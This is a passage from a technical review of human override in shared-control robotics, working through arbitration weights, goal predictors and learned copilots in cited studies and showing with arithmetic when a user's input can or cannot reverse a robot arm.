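# Human override in shared-control systems dominated by a learned component

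## What shared control is and what an override must do

In shared control, which many roboticists call shared autonomy, a person's input and a machine's own decisions jointly determine what a robot, cursor, catheter or vehicle does. For example, a user might be controlling a robot arm at a table with a cup on the left and a bottle on the right. The user pushes a joystick towards the cup, but the copilot, the machine's half of the system, has picked out the bottle as the likely target and steers the arm there. Which object the hand reaches depends on how the system combines the user's input with the copilot's, and under some rules the user can keep pushing left without ever getting the cup.

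*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces shared-control systems to 1963, when Goertz proposed manipulators for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise movements. The term "shared control" came later, from space robotics at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues that covers 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. The most common application in those papers was assistive robots for people with disabilities, followed by general manipulation and medical robots.

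### From the joystick to the motors

Dragan and Srinivasa describe the stages between the user's joystick input and the movement of the robot's hand. The system first interprets the input as a desired next position for the arm. A predictor then estimates which object the user wants. The simplest predictor picks the object nearest the hand, so if the hand starts closer to the bottle, it predicts the bottle whatever the user wants. A better predictor compares the path so far with the most direct path to each object. If the path so far would be a poor way to reach the bottle, the cup becomes more likely. The system then computes its own movement based on the predicted goal.

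The next step is arbitration, the rule that decides how much the user and the copilot each contribute. A number α, the arbitration weight, usually sets this split, from 0 (the user alone) to 1 (the copilot alone). The command is what goes to the motors after arbitration.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on the system's confidence in its prediction, and one measure of confidence they suggest is closeness to the predicted goal. With a joystick, the desired next position is only a small step from the arm's current position, so an early wrong guess can reinforce itself. If the copilot wrongly predicts that the user wants the bottle and moves the arm towards it, the arm is then closer to the bottle, which raises confidence and increases the copilot's share of control further.

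The learned component may sit at any of these stages. It may be the goal predictor, which Dragan and Srinivasa base on inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from people's movements what they seem to be minimising. It may be the arbitration rule, as in *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), which derives the blend from interaction with users because a hand-made rule can easily be too timid or too aggressive. Or it may be the action policy, which produces the movements themselves. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a large pretrained vision-language-action model as the policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm motions.

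A fault in the goal predictor, the arbitration or the action policy looks the same to the user, because in each case the arm goes to the bottle instead of the cup. The remedies differ, though. Steering steadily towards the cup may in time correct the goal predictor, but it will not change a fixed arbitration weight. An action policy that has never learned to grasp cups is little help even after the rest of the system has settled on the cup.

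### Four arrangements

The most literal way to share control is to blend the user's commands with the copilot's. Both run in parallel, and the system takes a weighted average. If one command aims for the cup and the other for the bottle, equal weights send the hand toward a point somewhere between them. Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 papers that blend inputs this way.

A second design feeds the user's command into a policy, and only the policy drives the machine. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) calls this policy shaping and describes the human and the machine as working in series. The joystick only supplies information, which the policy may or may not act on.

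*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) contrasts joystick control with two people carrying a table. If they pull in opposite directions, the table stops, so each has to take the other into account. A joystick user can't force the robot to do the same, and a robot that only maximises task performance will always go to the goal it scores highest, ignoring the user's input. The paper's test case is similar to the cup and the bottle. The user steers towards the left of two bottles, although the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy.

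Their solution is to add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity the robot maximises. During the task, the robot also estimates how readily this particular user will switch goals. It keeps heading for the better bottle if the user is adaptable, but if the user is stubborn, the expected penalties add up to more than the gain and the robot goes left. In an experiment with 51 people, this robot did better than one that simply followed the participants' preferences, and trust in it stayed high. But whether the user can prevail depends on the size of the penalty, which the designers chose. If it is small enough, the robot will not give way however stubborn the user is.

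In a third arrangement, which engineers call traded control, control passes wholly from one party to the other. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) excludes it from shared control because the human and robot do not act at the same time, but Hagenow and colleagues include it. The wider definition is better for studying overrides, since most people understand an override as taking back the controls. Zhou and colleagues built a version called Takeover, in which any joystick movement above a tiny threshold sets α to 0 and letting go sets it back to 1. Control can also pass to the robot, as in a system cited by Dragan and Srinivasa where the robot takes over to finish the grasp once the hand is close enough to its target.

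Finally, the user may choose a goal and leave the machine to carry it out. This is supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan introduced in 1967 for operators of remote robots. The user clicks on the cup, and the robot plans and performs the reach.

Real systems mix these. Zhou and colleagues also tested an equal blend (α = 0.5) that applies only while the user is pushing the stick. When the user lets go, the policy alone controls the arm.

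### Why designers let the copilot dominate

The most common reason is that the user's signal is poor. A single joystick gives two or three numbers at a time, while each action of the arm in *SAPS* takes seven. Signals from muscles or the brain are even harder to use. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes them as noisy, low in bandwidth and variable both between people and within one person. Hagenow and colleagues observe that with inputs like these, the raw signal is typically not enough to complete the task.

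Fatigue also matters. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* calls steering a robot through every motion "slow and tiresome". Distance also causes delay. Latency and a poor view of the scene ruled out direct control for many early space robots, so the robot had to make fast corrections locally.

Some tasks are also too hard for most users to do alone. Zhou and colleagues had 13 able-bodied people stack cups and take a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. The users succeeded in 34.5% of attempts when steering alone, and the policy succeeded in 8.3% alone. Together they succeeded in 64.3% to 77.4%, depending on the arbitration rule. Under the equal blend, the users were active 45.4% of the time and had half the weight while active, so their input works out to less than a quarter of the overall command. The copilot dominated this system, which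 nearly doubled the users' success rate.

*Assistive Teleoperation* reports that users prefer aggressive assistance on tasks that are very hard to do directly, and timid assistance when the robot has predicted the wrong goal. But the system has to set how strongly to assist before it has feedback on whether the prediction is wrong. Most designs base this on the system's confidence in its prediction, and Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, point out that users often lose authority when that confidence is high. If the prediction is confident and wrong, the user ends up fighting the assistance.

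The same problems that justify a strong copilot also make the user's attempts to override it fail. If the input is so noisy that the copilot has to clean it up, the copilot can treat a deliberate push to the left as more noise. A user who is too tired to steer the whole way is also too tired to hold a stick against a machine that pulls the other way. A delay that disrupts ordinary steering disrupts a correction just as badly.

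### What an override must do

An override is an act by which the user means to make the outcome differ from the one the copilot is pursuing. It is effective if four conditions hold:

1. The user's signal reaches the command.
2. The signal is strong enough to change the command in the way the user intends.
3. It acts in time.
4. Its cost, in effort and attention, is one the user can bear.

An override that the design provides but that fails one of these in use is nominal.

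An override is least certain to reach the command when a single policy drives the machine, as the case of the two bottles showed. It can also fail to reach the command for part of a movement. Dragan and Srinivasa mention a system for inserting a cylinder into a socket, in which the user pushes the cylinder in but the robot fully controls its angle, so the user cannot change the angle by pushing harder.

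The strength of an override depends on the arbitration rule at least as much as on the user. With α fixed at one half, a user who pushes exactly as hard as the copilot in the opposite direction stops the arm. This seems to have happened to Zhou and colleagues in simulation, in a task that required sustained motion against the policy. The equal blend had a success rate of 44.0%, the same as with no copilot, and did not lower the users' workload. Zhou and colleagues think the fixed weight is the likely cause.

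Another of their rules adjusts α to the angle between the user's motion and the policy's, so that the policy's share of the command falls as the two diverge. It had the best success rate in the simulation, 75.0%. The formula leaves the policy about 0.25% of the command when the user pushes directly against it, and half when the user pushes at a right angle. But suppose the user wants the cup while the policy is heading for the bottle, the two objects lie 60 degrees apart as seen from the hand, and neither side is rotating the hand. If the user points straight at the cup, the policy gets 95% of the command. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreement is a weak spot, and note that users can send the arm back the way it came by pushing against its heading. To override the policy, the user therefore has to know to pull back from the bottle rather than steer toward the cup.

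An override can take effect promptly and still be opposed or later reversed by the policy. On the real arm in *SAPS*, the system combines the two inputs 15 times a second, but the policy issues a new plan only about twice a second. A correction therefore enters the command almost at once, while the policy may keep pulling along its old plan for another half second. When the user opens or closes the gripper, the policy cannot reverse that for five seconds, but it can afterward. On slower machines, the problem is giving the user enough notice. Abbink and colleagues hold that in a conflict the robot should ensure the human has the time and ability to influence its actions. For example, a brain-controlled wheelchair has to announce a turn early enough for its user to overrule it.

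The fourth condition, cost, is the hardest to define. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models how likely a person is to use an override and derives a threshold at which human intervention becomes cost-effective. The paper tries this out on the task of holding a small drone at a set altitude. However, it considers the cost to the human-machine team, which may be quite different from what one user finds bearable.

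Zhou and colleagues tested one man with quadriplegia, who used his remaining shoulder movement to work large joysticks. On the real arm, he succeeded equally often with and without the copilot, and finished 15.5% faster with it. Yet he rated all three shared modes as more work than steering alone (36.7 to 44.2 on a 100-point scale, against 27.5) and ranked steering alone first. He was an unusually experienced operator and had no training with the copilot, so his ratings may not carry over to other users.

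### Goal, movement and stopping

Even an effective override may cover only part of what a person wants to control. The person may want to choose the goal, shape the movement towards it and stop the machine, but a design can allow any one of these without the others.

The user who clicks on the cup has full control of the goal but none of the movement. If the arm's path sweeps too close to a glass of water, clicking on the cup again won't help. With blending, the user influences the movement at every step but sets the goal only through the combined effect of those inputs. Even when the user and the policy are moving toward the same goal, conflicting movements can cause damage. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that is passing an obstacle on the left while the user wants to pass on the right, so the blended movement may drive straight into it.

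Stopping is easy to overlook because in plain remote control the user just lets go and the arm stays where it is. In *SAPS*, letting go hands the arm to the policy, which keeps moving it. None of the three arbitration rules in *SAPS* has a setting for keeping still, so a user who wants the arm to freeze needs a separate switch. Such a switch is useful for keeping the hand from the bottle, but it can't bring the hand closer to the cup. A user who cannot steer to the cup unaided can only stop the arm or let it go to the bottle.

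## Robot arms that blend the user's command with the machine's

When a robot arm blends two commands, simple arithmetic settles most disputes between the user and the copilot. Dragan and Srinivasa give the rule as

command = (1 − α) · U + α · P

where U is the next position the user asks for and P is the next position on the copilot's path to the goal it has predicted.

The formula also covers designs that don't look like averaging, because α can stay constant or change from moment to moment. Some older systems push a robot away from obstacles with an imaginary repulsive force, which amounts to blending the user's input with that force at a constant α. When a robot takes over to finish a grasp, α jumps from 0 to 1. If the prediction is right, blending makes the user's job easier, because a wider range of inputs ends at the goal. For example, the hand can still reach a cup after a push that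 would have missed it, because the copilot corrects the hand's path.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways of tying α to the robot's confidence. They measured confidence as c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. In the timid setting, α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the user never loses control entirely. In the aggressive setting, the robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

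Eight students used both settings to make a robot pick up an object from a table. A camera system tracked each student's body, and the pose of their own arm served as U. The table always held two objects, and the student had to fetch the farther one. In half of the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot treated whichever object was nearest as the target, which was wrong until the student had moved close enough to the farther one. The experimenters also varied the difficulty by placing the target either within easy reach or at the limit of what the interface could manage.

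Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. The aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but only because the experiment made the robot wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, every participant was faster with the aggressive setting. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that this setting would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16% of the time, though that figure is rough because the study had only eight participants.

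In the aggressive setting, some students followed the robot's motion without realising they were no longer in control, because the robot was doing what they wanted. Others preferred the timid setting on easy tasks, even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. In a shorter report on the study, Dragan and Srinivasa add that once users had seen the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive setting and could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right.

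When the robot set off towards the wrong object, the students corrected it by quickly moving their arms the other way. A robot in full control gives the user's input no weight in the blend, but the students' movements still changed its estimate of their goal. Its confidence in that estimate depended on d, the distance from the student's arm pose to the predicted object. Pulling away from the wrong object increased d and lowered the robot's confidence until it gave back control. A joystick user has much less room to do this, because their U stays close to the robot's hand.

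Aggressive help also made the students' commands less useful for correcting it. They moved less precisely in that setting, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that this made the students' goals significantly harder to predict.

### When pushing back reverses the arm

Suppose the hand is on a straight line between the cup and the bottle. The user pushes towards the cup at the highest speed the joystick allows, h, while the copilot heads for the bottle at speed r. The hand then moves towards the cup at

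(1 − α)h − αr

which is positive only if α is below h/(h + r). Above that threshold, no amount of pushing reverses the arm.

If the two speeds are equal, the threshold is one half. If that speed is 1, the hand moves towards the bottle at α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. At α = 0.8, the hand still moves towards the bottle at 60% of full speed while the user pushes the stick all the way in the opposite direction.

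To override the copilot at α = 0.8, the user would need to be able to command more than four times its speed, and at α = 0.95 more than 19 times. Slowing the copilot has the same effect, so if r is a quarter of h, the threshold for α rises to 0.8.

Objects seldom lie in exactly opposite directions, but the copilot can still overpower the user at smaller angles. If the cup and the bottle are 60 degrees apart as seen from the hand, and the speeds are equal, a user who points straight at the cup at α = 0.8 sends the hand in a direction only 11 degrees off the bottle. Aiming to the far side of the cup doesn't correct this, because the copilot's sideways pull is more than three times what the user can supply. The user can't steer the hand straight at the cup until α falls to about 0.54.

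Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a user can always escape a standstill, except in two odd cases. In one, the copilot opposes every input the user could make and α is exactly the same h/(h + r), so the two cancel out. In the other, the copilot commands no motion and has all the control. The theorem doesn't prevent the arm from moving steadily towards the bottle while the user pushes the other way, because a moving arm isn't stuck.

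### When the weight follows the robot's confidence

With a fixed α above the threshold, the user can never override the machine. Most designs let α vary with the predictor's confidence, so a user who keeps objecting can lower α. How long this takes depends on the predictor.

In the simplest case, α equals the probability that the predictor assigns to the bottle. It starts at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If each push towards the cup is three times more likely from someone who wants the cup than from someone who wants the bottle, each push divides the odds by three, and α falls to 0.86, then 0.68, then 0.41. If the user and the copilot command equal speeds, the arm continues towards the bottle at 0.73 of full speed after the first push and 0.36 after the second. It turns towards the cup only after the third. By then the predictor assigns the cup the higher probability, so a copilot that follows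 the more likely goal also steers towards the cup.

The factor of three comes from the predictor's model of how people steer. In the version Dragan and Srinivasa describe, a path's probability falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best route to the goal, for instance how much longer. How well a push separates the goals depends on how clear it is. If pushes are so noisy that each is only 1.2 times likelier when the user wants the cup, the user needs 17 of them to turn the arm. The predictor's starting confidence matters less, since five clear pushes are enough even when it starts at 0.99.

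Some recent rules respond directly to disagreement between the user and the robot, without waiting for the goal prediction to change. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) blends the user's command with that of a vision-language-action model. The robot's weight depends on two confidence values, one for what the user intends and one for the model's ability to do it. The formula then subtracts a disagreement term, which ranges from 0 when the commands point the same way to 1 when they are opposed. An S-shaped curve keeps the resulting weight between 0 and 1.

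Pushing directly against the robot therefore has a limited effect. It lowers a robot weight that would be 0.95 without disagreement to 0.87, and if the user and robot command equal speeds, the arm still moves the robot's way at three quarters of full speed. The weight falls below one half only if it starts below 0.73. The disagreement term also doesn't build up, so a tenth push has no more effect than the first unless the robot revises its estimate of the user's intent.

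*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot policy while it runs, gives the human more control when the human's and the policy's actions diverge, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the human's input is large. Input size is useful for an override because it is the only one of these factors the user can increase at will. Pushing harder increases both the command and its weight in the blend.

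### When the robot counts its own movement as evidence

In the worked example, the predictor learns only from the user's pushes. But many predictors use the hand's position or past movement, and the copilot produces much of that movement.

Suppose that after each push the hand moves towards the bottle, and the predictor counts this movement as evidence that doubles the odds of the bottle. Each round then divides the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, so the user needs eight pushes instead of three. If the movement triples the odds, it cancels the push, and confidence stays at 0.95 however long the user objects. With any larger factor, confidence in the bottle rises while the user is pushing towards the cup.

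In *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey describe this loop as a robot convincing itself of its own prediction. Their system infers the task from the arm's recorded positions and the user's commands, leaving out the robot's own actions. This removes the most direct form of the loop, but the robot still influences the evidence because its actions partly determine the arm's positions.

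They also point to an error that repetition cannot fix. Many systems choose from a list of known goals. If the user wants to open a fridge that is not on the list, the robot treats the attempt as a mistake every time and steers towards a goal that is. Each push in the cup and bottle example made the cup more likely only because the cup was one of the options. Jonnavittula and colleagues therefore add a second network that detects whether the current interaction resembles any earlier one. If it does not, the robot returns control to the user and can learn the new task from what the user then does.

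### A cap on the copilot's share

A simpler safeguard is to cap α. If the cap is below h/(h + r), the user can always reverse the arm, even if the predictor is wrong and the loop keeps it fully confident.

Capping the copilot's share of the command below one half is a disadvantage when the copilot is right, because more than half of the command is still the user's own noisy input. The timid setting in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment was a cap of this general kind. On hard tasks, where people most need help, it was slower for every student when the prediction was correct.

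Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, set the cap at 0.8 so that the user would always have some control. By the arithmetic above, this is too high to guarantee a reversal at equal speeds. The user's command also affects the robot's confidence in each object, which is 0.3 times the command's agreement with the direction to the object, plus 0.7 times a measure of nearness that is at most 1. If the command has unit length, pushing directly away from an object keeps confidence in it at 0.4 or lower, however near the hand is.

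The system was mainly meant to work without a list of known goals. A camera on the robot's wrist films the table, an object detector counts the objects, and a clustering algorithm divides the camera's depth points into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal. Eighteen people tried this vision-only system, plain joystick control, and a version with the same arbitration but a fixed list of goals.

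In one task that severely tested the cap, the target was behind two other objects, in the gap between them, and the fixed list contained only those two. The robot with the fixed list was therefore always confident about a wrong object. One participant thought the task was impossible and said that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop", as it alternated between the two objects. Belsare and colleagues say that users could work against the robot and reach the target only because it never had complete control.

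The geometry may explain why a share of one fifth was enough for the user here but would not be against a robot that pulled steadily the other way. A robot that pulls first to the left and then to the right partly cancels its own effect, while the user's steady push adds up. The geometry also made the robot harder to override. Someone steering for the gap between two objects is moving roughly towards both, so the confidence formula registers partial agreement with each of the wrong goals.

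Users could override the robot with the fixed list, but they were significantly slower than with the plain joystick and rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7, against 1.61 for the joystick. None of the 18 users preferred the fixed list for this task. The vision-only system, which could see the target, scored 2.11 for frustration and was significantly faster and less work than the fixed list.

In an ordinary pick-and-place task, the vision-only system was faster than the plain joystick, and its time was within about 10% of that of the fixed-list system, whose list was complete and correct for that task. When another person kept adding bottles to the table for the user to shelve, both kinds of assistance were faster than the joystick, and users rated the vision-only system as more helpful than the fixed-list system. Even so, three of the 18 users preferred the plain joystick in every task.

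The vision-only system had the same cap and blending rule as the version it beat, so its users had the same power to overrule the robot. They did better because the robot disagreed with them less often. A user who wanted to wipe up a spill, or had any other goal that is not an object, would have the same problem as the people who had to work against the fixed list.

### Learning the weight from experience

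Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2019), in *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy by Hindsight Data Aggregation*, replace the hand-made rule for α with a neural network. Once a user has finished a task, the system can identify which object the user was after. It can then work out the best direction at each moment of the attempt and the α that would have produced it. The network learns to predict this α from the robot's state, the scores for each possible goal and the user's command.

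Data from people steering alone would teach the network to give the robot too much control, because the best α is close to 1 whenever the prediction is right. Oh and colleagues therefore let people use the partly trained system, add those attempts to the data and train again, so that the network also learns from moments when the user and the robot disagree.

In pilot tests, eight people first used a hand-made rule while moving a simulated gripper on a screen with hand gestures. Shared control was faster than steering alone on an empty field but slightly slower when there were obstacles. The goal predictor had been trained only on steering without obstacles, so it misinterpreted the curved paths around them, and participants had to fight the controller. Five people then tried the learned rule, but only without obstacles. It beat steering alone, did about as well as the hand-made rule, and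 improved with more data. In one example where the robot had predicted the wrong goal, the network trained on 120 attempts gave control back to the user early in the movement, and the path was smoother than with the network trained on 30.

Unusually, the user sets the gripper's speed, and the copilot only turns the user's command toward its own, by a fraction α of the angle between them. A user who stops moving therefore stops the gripper, which many blended systems do not allow. Reversing the gripper is harder. If the robot has the wrong goal and the user pushes directly away from it at α = 0.8, the rule turns the command by 144 degrees. The gripper then approaches that goal at 81% of the speed the user commands, compared with 60% under ordinary blending, so pushing harder makes it approach faster.

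### A separate weight for each kind of movement

All the rules so far use the same α for position and rotation. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, argue that this takes too much control away from the user. In a typical system, α approaches 1 as the hand nears the object. If the user planned to position the hand first and rotate it afterwards, the robot is already controlling the rotation by then. Someone who wants to grasp an object from the side may find the robot forcing a grasp from the top.

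Their method calculates a separate α, the share of control, for each of the three directions of movement and the three of rotation. For each α, it computes one value from the robot's progress towards the goal and another from the position of the user's hand. It then picks a value between the two according to how willing the user is to accept help, which it estimates from changes in the user's speed.

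Ten people moved kitchen utensils from a holder to a bin using this method and a standard single α, with 90 runs per method. The experimenters deliberately made the task hard with a time delay, a single camera view and errors in the robot's goal positions. The new method was significantly faster (p = 0.014), and the arm's motion agreed more closely with the user's commands (p < 0.001), but the success rate was not significantly higher (p = 0.092). Recorded hand positions suggested that, with the single α, users were working against the robot near where they had to pick up the utensil.

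The experiment covers disagreement about how to reach a shared goal. It doesn't test what would happen if the user wanted a different utensil. A user who is unwilling to accept help also can't necessarily veto it. When the estimate of willingness drops to zero, α falls back to the share suggested by the user's hand position, which is large if the hand is near the robot's goal. The estimate can be zero both when the user is hardly changing speed and when the user is moving very fast, so two different behaviours can be read as refusal.

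### Averaging two safe commands

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, objects to the averaging itself. When the user and the robot choose opposite sides of an obstacle, as in the case Zhou and colleagues describe, both routes can be safe while their average is dangerous.

No choice of α resolves this well. Roughly equal weights are dangerous, a large α lets the robot override a safe choice by the user, and a small α gives the user no help. Trautman attributes the difficulty to the robot choosing its single best route before it takes into account what the user wants. He proves that averaging is the best solution when the robot's plan and the user's intention each have one clear favourite, but in general not when either has several. He also objects to predicting a goal from the user's input, planning a route to it and then averaging that route with the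 same input, because this counts the user's data twice.

His alternative keeps all the safe routes under consideration and looks for the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. If the robot slightly prefers going right but going left is also safe, the robot helps a user who steers left. Trautman notes that he had done no experiments.

Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, later ran an experiment with a simulated wheelchair. Ten able-bodied people drove it along a narrow corridor and through a doorway, using a joystick, switches around the head, or a tube that they sipped and puffed on. With the tube, they averaged 29.0 collisions without help, 9.4 with ordinary blending and 5.4 with a practical version of Trautman's method. With the head switches, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2. Both methods reduced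 collisions significantly with these two interfaces but made no significant difference with the joystick. Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well.

This partly answers the objection. Averaging did not cause the crashes that the theory predicts, but the blending in this experiment gave the robot a very high share of control near obstacles. The system avoided the dangerous middle path by overriding the user, which is one of the outcomes Trautman complained about. The experiment measured collisions, distance, time and satisfaction, but not how often people went round an obstacle on the side they had chosen.

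A later form of learned arbitration addresses the objection more directly by giving the user more control at decision points, where the robot has several ways to continue, such as two routes round an obstacle or two candidate objects. The system represents each option as a distribution of directions and checks whether the combined distribution has more than one peak. During training it earns a reward for following the user where there are several peaks and the robot where there is one. In tests with a robot arm it did better than direct control, but the users were simulated. It also depends on the robot recognising the choice. If the robot detects only the bottle, the distribution has one peak, and a user who wants the cup gets no extra control.

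Trautman's method has a similar limit. In the version that Ezeh and colleagues tested, the wheelchair always carries out one of the planner's velocities, and the user can only influence which one. The planner is designed to leave out any velocity that ends in a collision, so a user who wants to nudge a door open with the footrest can't do it by pushing harder.

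## Learned policies that treat the user's command as one input

A robot can feed the user's command into a learned policy that chooses the movement, instead of adding the command to the copilot's. Depending on its training, the policy may treat a push to the left as a sign that the user wants a cup on that side, or as a slip to correct. In the second case, pushing harder may not change the robot's movement.

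Whether the user can override such a system depends largely on two connections, one from the raw command to the motors and one from the command to the policy. Some designs have both and some have only one.

### The command as evidence about a hidden goal

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) treats every joystick input as evidence about the user's goal, which the robot can't observe. Blending usually gives little help until the robot is confident about one goal. But if a cup and a bottle are both at the far end of the table, the robot could help by moving toward them before it can tell which one the user wants.

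The system goes through these steps 50 times a second:

1. It reads the joystick as a velocity for the robot's hand.
2. It uses the input to update the probability that each object is the user's goal.
3. For each object, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching it after each movement the robot could make.
4. It averages these costs, weighted by the probabilities, and picks the movement that lowers the average fastest.
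5. It adds this movement to the user's velocity and sends the sum to the arm.

In symbols, the robot looks for the action a that minimises

Σ p(g) · Q(g, x, u, a)

where p(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the current position, u is the user's input, and Q is the cost of taking action a now and then acting perfectly for goal g. An exact solution would also have to consider how future inputs will change the probabilities, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming that the robot will find out the true goal at the very next step. In the experiments, the cost estimate also assumed that the user was about to let go and leave the robot to finish.

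The raw command still reaches the motors at full strength, because no factor of 1 − α shrinks it. Suppose the hand is again directly between the cup and the bottle, and the user's and the robot's commands have the same full speed. Far from both objects, the robot's pull towards each is proportional to that object's probability. If the bottle has a probability of 0.95, the net pull towards it is 0.90 of full speed, so a user who pushes the stick all the way towards the cup moves the hand towards the cup at a tenth of full speed.

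With pushes as clear as in the earlier blending example, the speed towards the cup rises to 0.27 after one push and 0.64 after two, whereas the blended arm was still moving towards the bottle at both points. If the robot is twice as fast as the user, the hand turns only after the second push. These figures are calculated from the formula. Javdani and colleagues did not measure how easily users could reverse the arm.

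In a grasping task comparing hindsight optimization with blending, ten people picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control (p = 0.007). They also tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One participant got faster with practice but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

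In the recordings, some users who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot control most of the movement and gave only enough input to select an object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In the example Javdani and colleagues plot, the user would sometimes have opposed the robot even if it had been helping them toward the right object, so the conflict was partly over how to reach it.

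In a second experiment, 22 people used a robot arm with a fork to spear one of three bites of food. They succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or steering alone. The bite's position estimated from the camera was sometimes slightly wrong, and when users tried to correct the fork, the system kept moving it back to the wrong spot, though some users managed to correct it anyway. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method for such corrections, and suggest detecting the conflict and reducing assistance.

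The fork problem is a small case of the missing-goal problem discussed earlier, because the right position was slightly away from a listed one. A user who wanted to reach a clear patch of plate would have the same difficulty, though their own velocity would still count in full. The experiment didn't test this, because every participant chose one of the three bites.

### Choosing among actions that the policy rates well enough

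*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a copilot that feeds the user's action into a neural network along with its sensor readings, instead of sending the action directly to the motors. The copilot doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how people steer. The network estimates a value for each action the machine could take, meaning the total future reward expected if the machine takes that action now.

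Reddy and colleagues' copilot discards actions whose values are too low and executes whichever remaining action is most similar to the user's. If it always took the action with the highest value, it could ignore the user completely. They wanted to avoid this because people steer by watching the effects of their actions, and their input gets worse if it has no effect.

*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018), a shorter account of the work, gives the exact test. The copilot subtracts the worst available action's value from every action's value, so the worst action scores zero. An action passes if its score is at least (1 − t) times the best score, where t is the system's tolerance. Reddy writes t as α, but it runs in the opposite direction from the arbitration weight. At t = 1 every action passes, so the user's is always executed, while at t = 0 only the best action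 passes.

Suppose an arm has four possible moves and the user pushes towards the cup. With these invented values, the tolerance decides what the arm does:

| Move | Value | Score (value minus worst) | t = 0.1 (pass mark 9) | t = 0.3 (pass mark 7) | t = 0.7 (pass mark 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the bottle | 6 | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Between the two | 4 | 8 | fails | passes | passes |
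| Towards the cup | 0 | 4 | fails | fails | passes |
| Away from both | −4 | 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| **What the arm does** | | | goes to the bottle | goes between the two | goes to the cup |

The system accepts the user's choice once t reaches 0.6. Below that, however long the user pushes towards the cup, the arm never moves straight towards it unless the values change. In blending, a user who can command a higher speed can cross the reversal threshold, but this method has no equivalent threshold.

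The user's action can change the values because the network takes it as an input when calculating them. If going to the cup after the user pushed towards it led to reward in training, a push raises the value of going there. If the network learned that such pushes make no difference to the best action, the values stay the same. The user's input can therefore affect both the values and the choice among the actions that pass. Only its use in that choice is guaranteed, and this helps only if an action the user would accept has passed.

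A fixed tolerance also gives the user a varying amount of freedom. Suppose moving away from both objects would now knock over a lamp, so the value of that move drops from −4 to −94. The other three scores become 100, 98 and 94, and at t = 0.1 the pass mark is 90. The user can now send the arm to the cup, because a move that nobody wanted got worse.

Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The copilot received the craft's position, angle and speed, but not the position of the flags. Players rarely won alone and did much better with the copilot. Four other people flew a real quadrotor and had to land it on a small pad with the camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot received the location of the pad, but not which object the pilot wanted to see.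 The pilot and copilot together did significantly better than either alone.

These are good tests of whether the user's signal matters, because the user had necessary information that the copilot lacked. A craft that reliably lands between flags the copilot can't detect must be responding to the player. But the experiments did not include a quadrotor pilot who wanted to land somewhere other than the pad. The copilot was trained with rewards for landing on the pad, so it would probably assign low values to moves away from the pad, and the tolerance test could exclude them.

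In principle, the user can teach the system a new goal, because part of the reward comes from the user, who might press a button after each attempt to indicate whether it succeeded. But deep reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so Reddy and colleagues trained the copilot in simulation first. Feedback given after an attempt also can't help the user override the copilot during it.

### A copilot that adds corrections

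More recent copilots often restore the direct connection and let the policy add a correction to the user's command, which engineers call a residual. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built one for assembly tasks with clearances below a millimetre. The user moves a small replica of the robot arm, and the position of the replica's hand becomes the target for the real one. The policy reads this target, the state of the arm and the positions of the objects. The robot then moves to

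user's target + scale × correction

where the scale converts the policy's output into a physical distance or rotation.

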